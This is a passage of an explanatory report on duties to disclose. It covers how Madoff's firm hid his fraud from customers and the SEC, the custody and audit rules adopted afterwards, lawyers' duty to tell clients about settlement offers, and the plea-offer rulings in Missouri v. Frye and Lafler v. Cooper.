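Requiring more detail in the confirmations would not have helped, because Madoff's firm controlled every record behind them. The computer had no credible execution times, so when regulators asked for them, DiPascali and others used a random number generator to break the trades into orders of different sizes at different times. They timed these fictitious orders for the European morning, when it was night in the United States, so that nobody could check them against the American record of prices. A detailed format can still expose a careless broker, or one whose figures must match somebody else's.

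### Why customers could not check

An investor's money often passes through three firms. An adviser decides what to buy, a broker carries out the trade, and a custodian, often a bank, holds the securities. If the adviser claims to have bought 500 shares, the custodian's statement will show whether they arrived. Madoff's firm did all three jobs, so it produced the confirmations, the monthly statements and the records of holdings itself.

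Customers could not get the missing evidence elsewhere. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), the firm's real trades appeared in data available only to regulators, Nasdaq and the clearing system. The funds that invested with Madoff and their auditors had no access to these data.

Receiving a withdrawal didn't prove that a client's statements were accurate, because Madoff paid withdrawals from the same bank account that received deposits. In 1992 a court-appointed receiver told him to liquidate the accounts of Avellino & Bienes, a firm that had raised money for him. He paid the full value shown on its statements, more than $300 million, while DiPascali fabricated records to support it. The receiver returned the money to thousands of investors, many of whom then opened accounts with Madoff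 directly.

Madoff also avoided customers whose employers might notice something wrong. Many financial institutions ask to see their employees' brokerage statements. When DiPascali learned of such a request, Madoff had the account closed.

Some outsiders still became suspicious. H. David Kotz, the Inspector General responsible for investigating the SEC itself, told the Senate that numerous private firms had looked into Madoff and decided that investing with him was unwise (*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, 2009). Several doubted that he could be trading so many options, because there was no sign of anyone trading them with him. These firms had enough evidence to stay away but no power to demand the records that would have proved the fraud.

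### Records that would have exposed the fraud

The most useful outside record was at the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which records how many shares each brokerage firm holds. In 2009, consultants for the Inspector General compared DTC's figures with Madoff's paperwork. On 26 January 2005, his firm held 90,200 shares of 14 large companies at DTC. Confirmations sent to Fairfield alone implied that it should have held 35,682,300, almost 400 times as many. Most of the shares it did hold probably belonged to its genuine market-making business.

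Trading data would also have given cause for suspicion. Statements for two funds run by Kingate, another Madoff client, showed more trading in each of the 14 stocks over four days in March 2005 than Madoff's entire firm had reported to Nasdaq. On 14 March, the two funds supposedly traded 1,643,600 Oracle shares, 12 times the firm's reported total of about 136,850.

The trading comparison does not prove fraud by itself, because Madoff claimed to trade in Europe and the American data did not include European trades. The consultants thought European trading was unlikely to explain the discrepancy, since few American shares changed hands in Europe before the US market opened. Examiners would still have had to check with European regulators or firms to rule it out.

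The supposed counterparties could have given more direct evidence, but only if someone contacted them. Madoff claimed to buy options privately from financial institutions, any of which could have denied the trades. DiPascali therefore kept lists of names that each audience was unlikely to contact, with European institutions for American regulators and auditors, and American dealers for the auditors of European investors.

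### What SEC staff failed to follow up

The SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008, and conducted three examinations and two investigations of his advisory business. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (Report OIG-509, 2009) describes what went wrong. SEC staff considered or requested outside records at least six times.

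| Year | Outside record | What SEC staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | DTC records | Got them from Madoff instead of DTC |
| 2003–04 | Trade data from NASD, FINRA's predecessor | Drafted a request but never sent it |
| 2005 | Records from Barclays, which Madoff said cleared trades in London | Learned of no recent trades in his account and did not follow up |
| 2006 | NASD information on his options | Learned that he had no positions on the date they asked about and took no further steps |
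| 2006 | Records from European counterparties | Drafted a letter but decided not to send it |
| 2006 | DTC records | Got his account number but never contacted DTC |

Asking Madoff for DTC's records provided no independent check on him. According to the SEC's complaint, DiPascali and others later forged DTC reports for auditors, matching the layout, font and paper of real ones. They also showed one investor a report on a screen and claimed it was a live feed from DTC.

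The examiners said they didn't send the NASD letter because reviewing the data would have taken too long. According to Kotz's expert, sending it would probably have been enough to reveal the fraud.

The reply from Barclays was more ambiguous than Kotz's testimony suggests. It reported no recent activity in Madoff's account but also mentioned that a Madoff company had a trading relationship with Barclays's British affiliate. The SEC supervisor assumed the trades had gone through a foreign broker. This was a reasonable guess, but nobody contacted the affiliate to check it, and the examiners did not remember seeing the reply.

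By 2006 Madoff had fewer ways to explain the missing trades. An SEC email from that May records his claim that he had no options contracts to show investigators. Extracts in the Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure* show that he testified later that month that all his advisory trades cleared through his DTC account. One call to DTC could have disproved this, and Madoff expected investigators to make it the following Monday. "I thought it was the end game, over," he later told Kotz's office, as The Royal Gazette reported. The fraud continued for another two and a half years.

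Kotz found no evidence that personal or financial ties to Madoff had influenced the staff's work. He blamed inexperience, poor planning and a narrow focus. The examiners mostly looked for front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of its customers' orders, which meant assuming that the orders existed. One team also believed it might face legal liability if it contacted the funds that had invested with Madoff.

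The failed examinations made the fraud more convincing because Madoff cited them to reassure hesitant investors. Kotz's office recommended that examiners contact outside parties directly about significant matters, such as whether trades took place and who held the assets. The SEC's examination office accepted this and the other 36 recommendations in the review.

### The custody rule after Madoff

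The SEC amended its custody rule for investment advisers, Rule 206(4)-2, in December 2009. Advisers who hold clients' assets or have the power to withdraw them must generally keep those assets with a bank, broker-dealer or other qualified custodian. The adviser must have a reasonable basis for believing that the custodian sends statements directly to clients at least every quarter. Before the amendment, an adviser could send the statements itself if an accountant made a surprise examination of the accounts once a year.

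The amended rule requires many advisers with custody of client assets to undergo an annual surprise examination. An independent accountant chooses the date, gives no warning, and varies the timing from year to year, which makes it harder to borrow assets or prepare documents just for the examination. The accountant verifies that the clients' assets exist and must notify the SEC within one business day of finding a material discrepancy.

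Direct statements would have done little to protect Madoff's customers, because his own firm was the custodian. The SEC still allowed this arrangement but added safeguards. If the adviser or an affiliate holds the assets, the adviser must obtain an independent accountant's annual report on the custodian's internal controls. The accountant must also verify that the custodian's records agree with those of an unaffiliated custodian, such as DTC. In Madoff's case, the accountant would have had to compare the 35.7 million shares with the 90,200.

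The accountant who does this work must be registered with, and subject to inspection by, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Outside review matters because a firm can fake its controls as well as its trades. Accounting Today's *SEC and DOJ Charge Bernie Madoff's Brother Peter* reports that the SEC charged Peter Madoff with falsifying records to make it appear that the firm had a working compliance programme.

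### Audits of broker-dealers

Madoff's auditor was a tiny accounting practice whose owner, David Friehling, pleaded guilty to fraud charges in 2009. Two complaints had questioned the auditor's independence, but the SEC's examination teams never investigated it. For most of the fraud, auditors of privately owned broker-dealers did not have to register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. In 2010, Congress gave the board authority over all broker-dealer audits.

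In 2013 the SEC also tightened its reporting rules for broker-dealers. Firms that hold customers' assets must file an annual report on how well they comply with the rules for protecting those assets, and an auditor must examine the report. Broker-dealers must also tell regulators every quarter whether and how they hold customers' assets.

### How well the repairs work

It is hard to measure how much fraud these rules prevent, because frauds that never begin cannot be counted. The best evidence in their favour is the consultants' comparison with DTC's records, which shows that a simple check would have revealed an enormous gap. However, some accountants may not perform the check well. PCAOB inspectors have found deficiencies in a large share of the broker-dealer audits they reviewed. A deficient audit gives customers less reason to rely on the accounts, though the accounts may still be accurate.

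The rules also leave gaps. An adviser that has custody only because it can deduct its fees does not need a surprise examination. A private fund can avoid both the examination and the direct statements by sending its investors audited accounts within 120 days of its financial year-end. Its investors then depend on the fund's auditor, as many of Madoff's victims did when they invested through funds such as Fairfield.

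An accountant may also start from an incomplete list of clients. When Madoff registered as an adviser in 2006, he disclosed only 23 of his several thousand accounts. Checking those 23 with their owners would not have revealed the others.

Even asking an outsider for confirmation can fail if the representative controls where the request goes. In 2012 Russell Wasendorf, head of the futures broker Peregrine Financial Group, confessed to forging bank statements for nearly 20 years. Futures brokers fall under different rules, and his regulator had been writing to the bank to confirm his balances. Wasendorf had given a post-office box as the bank's address, so he received the letters and forged the replies. His fraud ended when the regulator switched to contacting banks electronically.

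## Lawyers and civil settlement offers

American lawyers must tell their clients about settlement offers because the client decides whether to settle. The duty is less formal than a stockbroker's. A phone call can satisfy it, the general rule sets no deadline in days, and lawyers do not have to produce a standard document that an inspector could look for later.

The duty affects many people because few civil cases reach a verdict. Daly's *Duty to Disclose All Settlement Offers* (2004) puts the share that settle at 95% to 98%. The true figure may be lower, since courts dismiss some cases and plaintiffs drop others, but for most clients an offer matters more than a trial.

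### Who decides, and what the lawyer must pass on

The American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organisation, publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted with changes. Rule 1.2(a), quoted in the ABA's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), requires a lawyer to "abide by a client's decision whether to settle a matter". A lawyer may advise against an offer, but may not reject or accept one on his own authority. The Supreme Court of Missouri held in *In re Coleman* (2009) that a lawyer broke the state's version of the rule by accepting a settlement in a wrongful death case without his client's consent.

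Rule 1.4, on communication, requires a lawyer to "promptly inform" the client of any decision that needs her informed consent, and to explain enough for her to make it. The rule itself does not mention offers. Under official comment 2, a lawyer who receives a civil settlement offer or a criminal plea offer from opposing counsel must promptly tell the client its substance. The New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.4. Client Communications* and the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-501.4. Communications* both reproduce this comment.

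The comment makes an exception if the client has already indicated that the proposal will be acceptable or unacceptable, or has authorised the lawyer to accept or reject it. Suppose the woman suing her former employer tells her lawyer that she will not take less than $50,000. If the company offers $30,000, the lawyer can refuse without calling her. An offer of $45,000 and her old job back is harder, because she may not have been thinking about the job when she named her figure. Her instruction can also go out of date, since she might accept $45,000 if the judge excludes her best witness.

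A lawyer may sometimes delay bad news. Comment 7 gives the example of a psychiatric diagnosis when hearing it could harm the client. But a lawyer may not withhold information to serve his own interest or convenience, or a third party's.

### Stricter versions in California and Washington, D.C.

California has a separate rule for offers, Rule 1.4.1 in the State Bar of California's *Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), which requires a lawyer to promptly communicate "all amounts, terms, and conditions" of any written settlement offer. A lawyer who reports the $60,000 but leaves out a clause forbidding the client to discuss the case plainly breaks this rule. He could try to argue under the Model Rule that he had passed on the substance of the offer.

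California's rule is looser for oral offers. A comment to the rule requires the lawyer to report an oral offer if it is a "significant development", and the lawyer decides whether it is. Shelly Skinner, a former ethics counsel at the National Labor Relations Board, notes that the comment also omits the word "promptly", and she advises lawyers to treat oral and written offers alike. The most important offer in a case may be an oral one made in a courthouse corridor.

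The D.C. Bar's *Rule 1.4* includes the duty to report offers in the rule itself, without the exceptions in the Model Rule's comment. Under the D.C. comments, a client who has delegated authority should still be told the status of the matter, though she can expressly agree not to receive certain information.

| | Which civil offers | What the lawyer must report | Effect of advance instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
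| Model Rule 1.4, comment 2 | Written and oral | The substance | Can remove the need to report |
| California Rule 1.4.1 | Written, and oral if significant | Every term of a written offer | Can let the lawyer respond, but he should still report |
| D.C. Rule 1.4(c) | Written and oral | The substance | No exception in the rule, but the client can decline information |

The California entry on advance instructions follows Fellner and Powell-Chen (2017). Before the rule took effect, they argued in *Communication of settlement offers (Rule 1.4.1)* that a lawyer's authority to answer an offer cannot replace the duty to report it. This seems the better policy, because a client who gave her lawyer a limit in March can reconsider it in June if she knows what the company has been offering.

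Courts have also refused to recognize exceptions to the duty. In *Victorino v. FCA*, a 2017 class action that Skinner describes, the plaintiff's lawyer did not relay a written settlement offer to the plaintiff. The plaintiff's side argued that the offer was legally invalid, that the plaintiff would have rejected it anyway, and that the defendant had made it only to create a conflict of interest. The court found that California's rule at the time had no exception for any of these reasons, and it questioned whether the lawyer could be trusted to represent the class.

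These rules require that the client learn of the offer, though none requires the lawyer to report it in writing. In this respect they are stricter than the rule on trade confirmations, which a broker satisfies by sending the notice. In a case in the records of the Vermont Department of Libraries, a landlord's lawyer offered in writing to return 20% of the rent that two tenants had paid into court. The tenants' lawyer forwarded the letter six days later to an address that he knew, or should have known, was out of date. One of the tenants would have accepted the offer, but she never received it.

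### How fees affect what lawyers report

A lawyer's fee can give him a reason to describe an offer as better or worse than it is. Suppose a plaintiff's lawyer takes a third of whatever she recovers, and the company she is suing offers $60,000. The lawyer thinks another 200 hours of work would raise the offer to $90,000. Her share would rise from $40,000 to $60,000, and his fee would rise from $20,000 to $30,000, which is only $50 for each extra hour. He could probably earn more on other cases, so he has a reason to tell her that $60,000 is the company's final offer.

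If the same lawyer charged $300 an hour, the extra work would earn him $60,000 but add only $30,000 to the settlement, leaving the client $30,000 worse off. The lawyer would then have a reason to disparage the first offer or delay mentioning it.

A lawyer on a contingent fee may also hold out too long. Skinner describes a State Bar opinion about a plaintiff's lawyer who received a $20,000 offer after putting in work worth $100,000. Settling would have paid her far less than that, so she might have preferred to risk a trial. The opinion concluded that she had to report the offer and settle if the client wished. In California, a lawyer who wilfully delays a client's case for his own gain commits a misdemeanour, punishable by up to six months in jail or a fine of up to $2,500.

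Lawyers can usually bear more risk than their clients. A 50% chance of winning $150,000 is worth $75,000 on average, which is more than a guaranteed $60,000. A lawyer with 40 such cases can expect the wins to make up for the losses, while a client with one case may end up with nothing.

Some lawyers withhold offers for reasons that seem kind. Daly imagines a poor client who would eagerly accept a low offer because it is more money than he has ever had, and a lawyer who doesn't tell him about it because the lawyer expects to win more. Bar committees and courts have consistently condemned withholding offers for this reason too. The lawyer can instead explain why the offer is low, and the client may still have good reasons to take it.

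### A $1 million offer that the lawyer rejected

The Illinois Appellate Court's *First National Bank of LaGrange v. Lowrey* (2007) shows how hard it can be to establish what a lawyer told his client. Mary King hired John Lowrey to sue a doctor and a hospital over injuries her son Jordan suffered at birth. On 28 October 1996, in a judge's chambers, the defendants offered $1 million, while Lowrey was asking for $8.5 million. The case went to trial, and the jury found for the defendants, so the family got nothing.

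King testified that Lowrey told her about the offer by phone after he had turned it down. In her account, he said, "Oh, by the way, they made some ridiculous offer", and when she asked whether they could go back and accept, he told her it was too late. Lowrey testified that he had called her before turning it down and that she had agreed to reject it.

Lowrey had no document showing that he had told her about the offer or that she had refused it. His accounts also differed. In written answers before the trial, he described a face-to-face meeting in November, but at trial he described a phone call on 29 October.

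The opposing lawyer, Charles Reiter, gave the most damaging evidence. He remembered the rejection coming in the judge's chambers on the same morning as the offer, and he believed the judge had passed it on. If he was right, Lowrey could not have waited to speak to King the next day before rejecting the offer. Reiter also said the $1 million stayed available until the verdict, although he admitted he never told Lowrey this. He was recalling a conversation from almost nine years earlier, and a dated letter would have been stronger evidence. But unlike King and Lowrey, he had no obvious stake in the result.

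Steven Lubet, a law professor who testified for King's side, said Lowrey had told her too little even if his own account was true. Lubet said she needed to know that Lowrey thought the defendants had more than $1 million to offer, how the judge had ruled on important evidence, how the settlement would affect her medical bills, and how much of the money her son would receive. By Lowrey's figures, his fee would have been about $262,000 and his costs between $160,000 and $180,000, leaving between $558,000 and $578,000. Lowrey conceded that it might not have been clear to her that his fee would come out of the settlement.

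The jury awarded the full $1 million, and the appellate court upheld the verdict.

### What the client must prove

A client who sues her lawyer over an unreported settlement offer must show that the other side made the offer, that her lawyer failed to pass it on, that she would have accepted it, and that she lost money as a result. In Illinois, she will usually also need an expert to testify about what a competent lawyer would have done. She may not have to prove that she would have won the original case. An opinion in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Ignotov v. Reiter* (1986) explained that the damages there were for a lost opportunity to settle.

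Letters from the opposing lawyer are the best evidence of the offer, because they record its terms and date and the client's own lawyer did not write them. They may also show how long the offer stayed open. Her lawyer should have them on file, and if he has lost or removed them, the other side may still have copies. She can compare the letters with what her lawyer sent her. If the offer was oral, she has to rely on the opposing lawyer's memory, as King did.

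A client who sues her lawyer over a settlement offer has to persuade a jury that she would have accepted it, and no letter can prove that. The jury hears her claim after the trial has gone badly, when almost anyone would wish they had settled. In *Masterson v. Clark*, a New York case published by FindLaw, the jury decided that a woman who had lost a medical malpractice suit would not have settled it during the trial. The trial judge set that finding aside, but the appeals court restored it. Clients in another New York case on FindLaw lost because they had not shown that they would have accepted a county's offer.

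King's claim that she would have accepted the offer had weaknesses. Her son's care had cost more than $100,000 a year, so $1 million would not have lasted long, and she had told Lowrey she wanted to win. A lawyer testifying for the defence thought refusing the offer was the right decision. But King said she was not a risk taker and would have settled against Lowrey's advice, and the jury believed her. Because Jordan was a child, King also had to show that a judge would have approved the settlement. The appellate court concluded that a judge would have done so because the family could easily lose at trial.

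Even a client who proves all this may recover little. In *Moores v. Greenberg* (1987), a case before the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, an injured longshoreman named Ralph Moores had sued some shipowners. There was evidence that they offered $70,000 and then $90,000, and that his lawyer, Nathan Greenberg, reported neither offer. Moores lost at trial and then sued Greenberg, who argued that the offers had been too small to mention. The court left open whether a lawyer must report a patently unreasonable offer, but held that a jury could find that the $90,000 offer was reasonable enough that Greenberg should have told Moores about it.

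The jury awarded Moores $12,000. It started with the $90,000 and subtracted what he would have owed to others:

$90,000 − $30,000 (Greenberg's fee) − $5,000 (costs) − $43,000 (repayment to an insurer) = $12,000

Moores objected to deducting the fee, and courts in Minnesota, New York and New Jersey had refused to make similar deductions. They reasoned that a negligent lawyer should not in effect collect his fee, or that the client had to pay a second lawyer to sue the first. The First Circuit answered that damages should compensate the client without punishing the lawyer, and that Greenberg's work had produced the offer. Without the deduction, Moores would have received $42,000. He had to pay his new lawyers out of his actual award, so a client with a smaller offer might reasonably decide not to sue.

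The case also complicates the simple explanation based on fees. Greenberg would have earned $30,000 if Moores had accepted the offer, and he earned nothing from the trial, so he may just have been too confident of winning.

Clients who are defendants face the same problem of proving a loss. In *Coastal Orthopaedic Institute, P.C. v. Bongiorno* (Massachusetts Appeals Court, 2004), a medical practice argued that its lawyers had not told it about a settlement offer. The claim failed because the practice could not show that the lawyers' alleged silence had affected the amount it paid.

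### How clients find out

*Settlement Malpractice*, an article in the University of Chicago Law Review, lists things a client cannot see when her lawyer brings her an offer, such as whether the lawyer received it a week ago or has already told the other side that the client would accept.

In a case before the Washington Supreme Court (1931), a lawyer offered his client $800 for an injury claim and then tried to get him to sign a release for $900. The client heard from someone else that the other side had offered $2,000. He hired a new lawyer, who settled for that amount, and the state's board of law examiners recommended a one-year suspension for the first lawyer.

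Clients can learn from public court records that their lawyer has invented a whole case. In a Louisiana disciplinary case on FindLaw, a lawyer missed the deadline for suing his client's employer, told her that he had received an offer, and paid her $6,000 from his firm's trust account. She grew suspicious, searched the courthouse records, and found that he had never filed the suit. In an Ohio case, also on FindLaw, a couple signed a settlement agreement that their lawyer had fabricated. When a $10,000 instalment did not arrive, they went to another lawyer, who checked the court records and found no lawsuit.

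Courthouse records would not have helped Moores or King. Their lawsuits were real, but parties do not normally file settlement offers with the court, so a client can read the whole public file without learning that she missed an offer.

The other side seldom has a reason to correct a lawyer's report, but in a class action it can use a failure to report offers to attack the lawyer who represents the class. This happened in *Victorino*. In *Abraham v. Volkswagen* (1991), which Daly discusses, the carmaker persuaded a court to sanction a lawyer who had rejected offers without telling his clients. He had thought the settlements would break the rules for class actions.

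### Discipline

State authorities can discipline a lawyer even if the client lost nothing. In California, a wilful breach of the professional rules is enough for discipline, although a breach does not by itself entitle the client to damages. Discipline is therefore the more realistic remedy for a client who cannot prove that she would have accepted the offer, or whose loss is too small to justify a lawsuit, but it does not compensate her for the lost settlement.

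Penalties vary by case. According to Bloomberg Law's *Iowa Lawyer Suspended for Accepting Settlement Client Rejected* (2020), a lawyer representing a mother and her child, who had been exposed to lead paint, did not tell the mother about one settlement offer and accepted another that she had already refused. The Iowa Supreme Court suspended him for three months. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Lawyer who offered client phony settlement suspended*, an Indianapolis lawyer was suspended for 180 days without automatic reinstatement for telling a client about a phony $40,000 settlement offer from someone she had never sued.

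Lawyers who fail to report offers often neglect the case in other ways. In an opinion from the Maryland Courts, a lawyer did not tell two clients about an insurer's offer. He also failed to find an address for the defendant, let the court dismiss the case, and did not tell the clients about the dismissal. Disciplinary authorities can prove such neglect from court files, and may discover the unreported offer in the process. An otherwise diligent lawyer who conceals one offer is less likely to be investigated.

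### Reporting one's own mistakes

The ABA's ethics committee has used Rule 1.4 as the basis for duties that the rule's text does not spell out. Formal Opinion 512 applies it to lawyers' use of generative AI, and Formal Opinion 481, issued earlier, in 2018, uses it to require lawyers to promptly tell current clients about their own material errors. According to McGuireWoods' *ABA-481*, an error is material if a disinterested lawyer would think it reasonably likely to harm the client, or if it would reasonably make the client consider dismissing the lawyer, even if it did no harm.

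A lawyer who finds a forgotten settlement offer on Monday, after it expired on Friday, must therefore tell the client. She may still be able to ask the other side to renew it. If the other side agrees, the lawyer has caused no loss, but the client might still want a more careful lawyer.

The opinion is guidance, and states can adopt different rules. Minnesota's regulators had reached a similar position earlier. *Disclosing errors*, from the Minnesota Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board, describes a long-standing duty to disclose errors that could reasonably support a malpractice claim. Under either version, a lawyer must give his client the evidence for a lawsuit against himself, and a lawyer who deliberately hid an offer seems unlikely to comply. The duty will probably do more good with honest lawyers who have made mistakes and are tempted to say nothing.

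The duty also ends with the representation. The ABA Journal's *Lawyers must inform current clients when they make material errors* reports that lawyers need not tell former clients about material errors. A lawyer who finds an unopened settlement offer while clearing out the file of a lost case has no duty under the Model Rules to tell the former client, even though that client may have lost the most.

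### What complaint counts leave out

State disciplinary agencies publish yearly counts of complaints, and poor communication is usually among the most common grounds. These counts are weak evidence of how often lawyers fail to pass on offers, because the "communication" category can include both unreturned calls and a hidden $90,000 offer, and many complaints never lead to a finding of misconduct.

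The counts probably miss most of the concealed offers, because a client who never hears of an offer doesn't know to complain. They may also include some offers that lawyers reported properly. A client who refused $60,000 and then lost at trial may honestly remember the conversation differently from her lawyer, and without a letter, an investigator may be unable to tell who is right.

Researchers could get a better estimate by sampling closed cases, asking the opposing lawyers what they had offered and when, and then asking the clients which offers they had heard about. Confidentiality would make this difficult, since many settlements forbid the parties to discuss them and lawyers need their clients' permission to share their files.

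## Defence lawyers and plea offers after Missouri v. Frye

In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court held that defence lawyers have a constitutional duty to tell their clients about formal plea offers, in which a prosecutor proposes a lighter charge or sentence in return for a guilty plea. Professional rules already required lawyers to report plea offers promptly, for example in a comment to the Missouri Supreme Court's *Rule 4-1.4 Communication* (1985), but disciplining a lawyer does not shorten the client's sentence. If a lawyer breaches the constitutional duty, the client can challenge the conviction or sentence itself.

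### The offers Galin Frye never heard about

In August 2007, prosecutors in Boone County, Missouri, charged Galin Frye with driving on a revoked licence. He had three earlier convictions for the same offence, so they charged it as a felony, with a maximum of four years in prison. On 15 November the prosecutor wrote to Frye's lawyer offering two options. If Frye pleaded guilty to the felony, the prosecutor would recommend a three-year sentence, take no position on probation, and ask for ten days in jail. If he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, with a maximum of one year, the prosecutor would recommend 90 days. Both options expired on 28 December.

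The lawyer highlighted parts of the letter, so he had read it. According to the state appeals court's later opinion, *Galin E. Frye vs. State of Missouri* (2013), republished by Ott Law Firm, his office had stamped it as received on 19 November. He had Frye's address in St. Louis, but his file contained no letter forwarding the offer, and he could not recall contacting Frye while the offer was open. He left a note about the offer for the colleague who covered Frye's hearing on 4 January. The offer had expired by then, and Frye testified that the colleague did not mention it either.

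Police had arrested Frye again on 30 December for driving on a revoked licence. In March 2008 he pleaded guilty to the felony without a plea agreement. The prosecutor recommended the same sentence as in the first option, but the judge rejected it and sent Frye to prison for three years. Frye testified that he learned of the offers only after he was in prison.

Frye had stronger evidence than King, the client in the Illinois malpractice case, because the prosecutor had put the offer in a dated letter.

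### What the Supreme Court required

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees defendants a lawyer's help, and courts read this as a right to effective help. Under *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), a defendant who complains about his lawyer must show that the lawyer's work fell below a reasonable professional standard and that there is a "reasonable probability", which the Court defined loosely, that this affected the result. Missouri did not defend the conduct of Frye's lawyer, but argued that Frye had no right to a plea offer and had later pleaded guilty in a fair proceeding. It also argued that making the state bear the consequences of a defence lawyer's mistake was unfair, since conversations between lawyers and clients are privileged and the prosecutor could not have known of the mistake.

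Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five of the nine justices, conceded that these arguments had some force. But guilty pleas produced 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state ones, so the promise of a fair trial did little for most defendants. *Pleading with the Past* (Werner, 2021) cites an estimate that pleas resolve 56% to 87% of state cases when dismissed cases are counted too. Even at the low end, plea negotiations decide more cases than trials do.

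The Court held that, as a general rule, defence lawyers must tell defendants about formal plea offers whose terms may favour them. It left any exceptions for later cases and did not decide what a lawyer must do about an informal offer.

To obtain relief, a defendant must show a reasonable probability that he would have accepted the offer and that it would have led to a better result, such as a lesser charge or less time in prison. If state law allowed the prosecutor to cancel the deal or the judge to refuse it, the defendant must also show a reasonable probability that they would not have done so. A reasonable probability is one "sufficient to undermine confidence in the outcome", which can be less than an even chance.

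Frye met the first condition easily. He had pleaded guilty to the more serious charge with no promise in return, so he would presumably have accepted the misdemeanour offer. The condition about the prosecutor and judge was harder to meet because he had been arrested again, and the Court sent the case back to the Missouri courts to decide it.

### The dissent

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by three other justices, thought that the Sixth Amendment protected the fairness of convictions, not of plea bargaining. Frye had admitted his guilt after accurate legal advice, and had lost only the chance of a bargain that the prosecutor could have withdrawn anyway. The majority answered that a right to counsel would be worth little if it did not cover the stage where most cases are decided.

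Scalia's other main objection was practical. He called the test "retrospective crystal-ball gazing posing as legal analysis", because a court would have to guess what a prosecutor and a judge, both with wide discretion, would have done years earlier. Kennedy replied that prosecutors and judges generally know which bargains are acceptable in their courts, so it should not usually be hard to tell whether a particular fact would have prevented a deal. Scalia said he knew of no basis for that assumption.

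He also asked how courts would judge a lawyer whose style was to refuse all but the best offers. The majority avoided the question, since Frye's lawyer had not made a tactical choice. One advantage of a duty to pass on offers is that a court can decide whether a lawyer met it without judging how well he negotiated.

Scalia suggested that a legislature could deal with the problem more precisely, starting by penalizing the lawyers. Penalties might deter lawyers, but they would have left Frye with his three-year sentence.

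### Frye's case on remand

In January 2013, the Missouri Court of Appeals found that state law let both the prosecutor and the judge stop the deal. A Missouri prosecutor can withdraw an offer, even one the defendant has accepted, until the judge accepts the plea. Judges have "virtually unlimited discretion" to refuse a plea. Frye therefore had to show a reasonable probability that neither would have stopped the deal.

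Frye's new arrest gave the prosecutor and judge a reason to back out of a plea deal, but it came two days after the offers expired, and the record did not show whether either of them knew about it when he pleaded guilty. The judge later rejected the prosecutor's recommendation, which suggests that the first option might have done Frye little good. The second looks more valuable because the prosecutor alone decides what to charge. If the judge had accepted a plea to the misdemeanour, he could not have sentenced Frye to more than a year.

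The trial-level court had made no findings on these questions, because nobody knew they were relevant until the Supreme Court ruled. The appeals court therefore sent the case back for findings and, if Frye wanted one, another hearing. By then more than five years had passed since the prosecutor's letter. A three-year sentence imposed in May 2008 would have ended in 2011 even if Frye had served all of it.

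### Georgia and Florida

Werner compared how state courts decide what the prosecutor and judge would have done. Georgia courts tend to presume that an offer would have gone through unless something in the record suggests otherwise. In *State v. Lexie* (2015), a client turned down a plea offer after his lawyer told him that he would turn in his bar card if they lost. The appeals court upheld relief, partly because the prosecutor had been willing to keep the offer open for a few days and nothing indicated that he would have withdrawn it. In *Walker v. State* (2018), however, the prosecutor had made an offer mistakenly believing that the defendant faced at most 20 years, when he actually faced life. The court doubted that the offer would have survived once the prosecutor noticed the mistake.

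Georgia is stricter about proof that the defendant would have accepted the offer, and its supreme court has looked for evidence from the time the offer was made. That is reasonable when a defendant knew about an offer and received bad advice, but it is harder on someone in Frye's position, who could not have reacted to an offer he had never heard of.

Florida courts put more of the burden on the defendant. Before 2012, a Florida defendant did not have to prove that the judge would have accepted a plea deal, because the state's supreme court considered the question too speculative. The court added this requirement in *Alcorn v. State* (2013) to follow *Frye*, which made some claims harder to win in Florida even though *Frye* had extended defendants' rights. Florida appeals courts have since rejected motions only because they did not state that the prosecutor would have kept the offer open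 and the judge would have accepted it, though defendants were allowed to amend them.

The judge may not know whether he would have accepted a plea. In *George v. Jones* (2018), the judge who had handled the case testified that he would have to speculate about whether he would have accepted a 52-month plea. The Florida court counted this against the defendant, and a federal court upheld the decision. A 2013 opinion in a Texas Court of Criminal Appeals case had warned that judges and prosecutors were unlikely to be certain what they would have done, even if they remembered the case, and concluded that the burden of proof made such claims futile.

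Some defendants do win, so that conclusion goes too far. In *Green v. Attorney General* (2016), a lawyer had not told the defendant about a plea offer, and Florida disputed only whether the judge would have accepted it. A federal court found that the judge would have. It reasoned that prosecutors do not normally make offers they expect the judge to refuse, and that judges tend to defer to the lawyers early in a case and have strong incentives to approve pleas.

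Werner prefers the presumption, and the argument for it is strongest when the lawyer concealed the offer. The prosecutor's office knows its own practices and can explain why it would have withdrawn the offer, while the defendant had no reason to collect evidence about an offer he did not know existed.

### How often these claims succeed

Claims about lost plea offers do not appear to have a published success rate. Werner does not calculate one, and warns that the available cases are a poor sample. Trial-level records are hard to obtain, and a defendant's win at trial level may never appear in the published decisions if the state does not appeal. In several Florida cases, an appeals court sent a promising claim back to the trial court, and the next record of it was a one-word decision upholding a denial. Werner thinks this suggests that the test is a serious obstacle, but allows that unreported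 successes or new evidence might explain part of the pattern.

Jed Rakoff, a federal judge, doubted the majority's view that the rulings would lead to few additional claims. He also worried that lawyers would protect themselves by urging clients to take the first offer, before either side understood the strength of the case. A duty to report an offer does not require a lawyer to recommend it, but a lawyer who fears a later complaint may find it safer to recommend it as well.

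### What a successful defendant receives

*Lafler v. Cooper*, which the Supreme Court decided on the same day as *Frye*, sets out the remedy. Anthony Cooper turned down an offer of roughly four to seven years after his lawyer allegedly told him that the prosecution could not prove intent to murder because Cooper had shot the victim below the waist. A jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to 15 to 30 years.

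The Court held that the prosecution must make Cooper's original offer available again, as Marquette University Law School notes in a commentary on the case. If the defendant lost only a shorter sentence, the judge can impose the sentence offered, keep the one from the trial, or choose something in between. The judge may consider whether the defendant had been willing to accept responsibility and what the court has learned about the crime since the offer. Albert Alschuler, a law professor whom Werner quotes, was astonished that a judge could find a violation of the defendant's rights and then do nothing about it.

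### Putting the offer on the record

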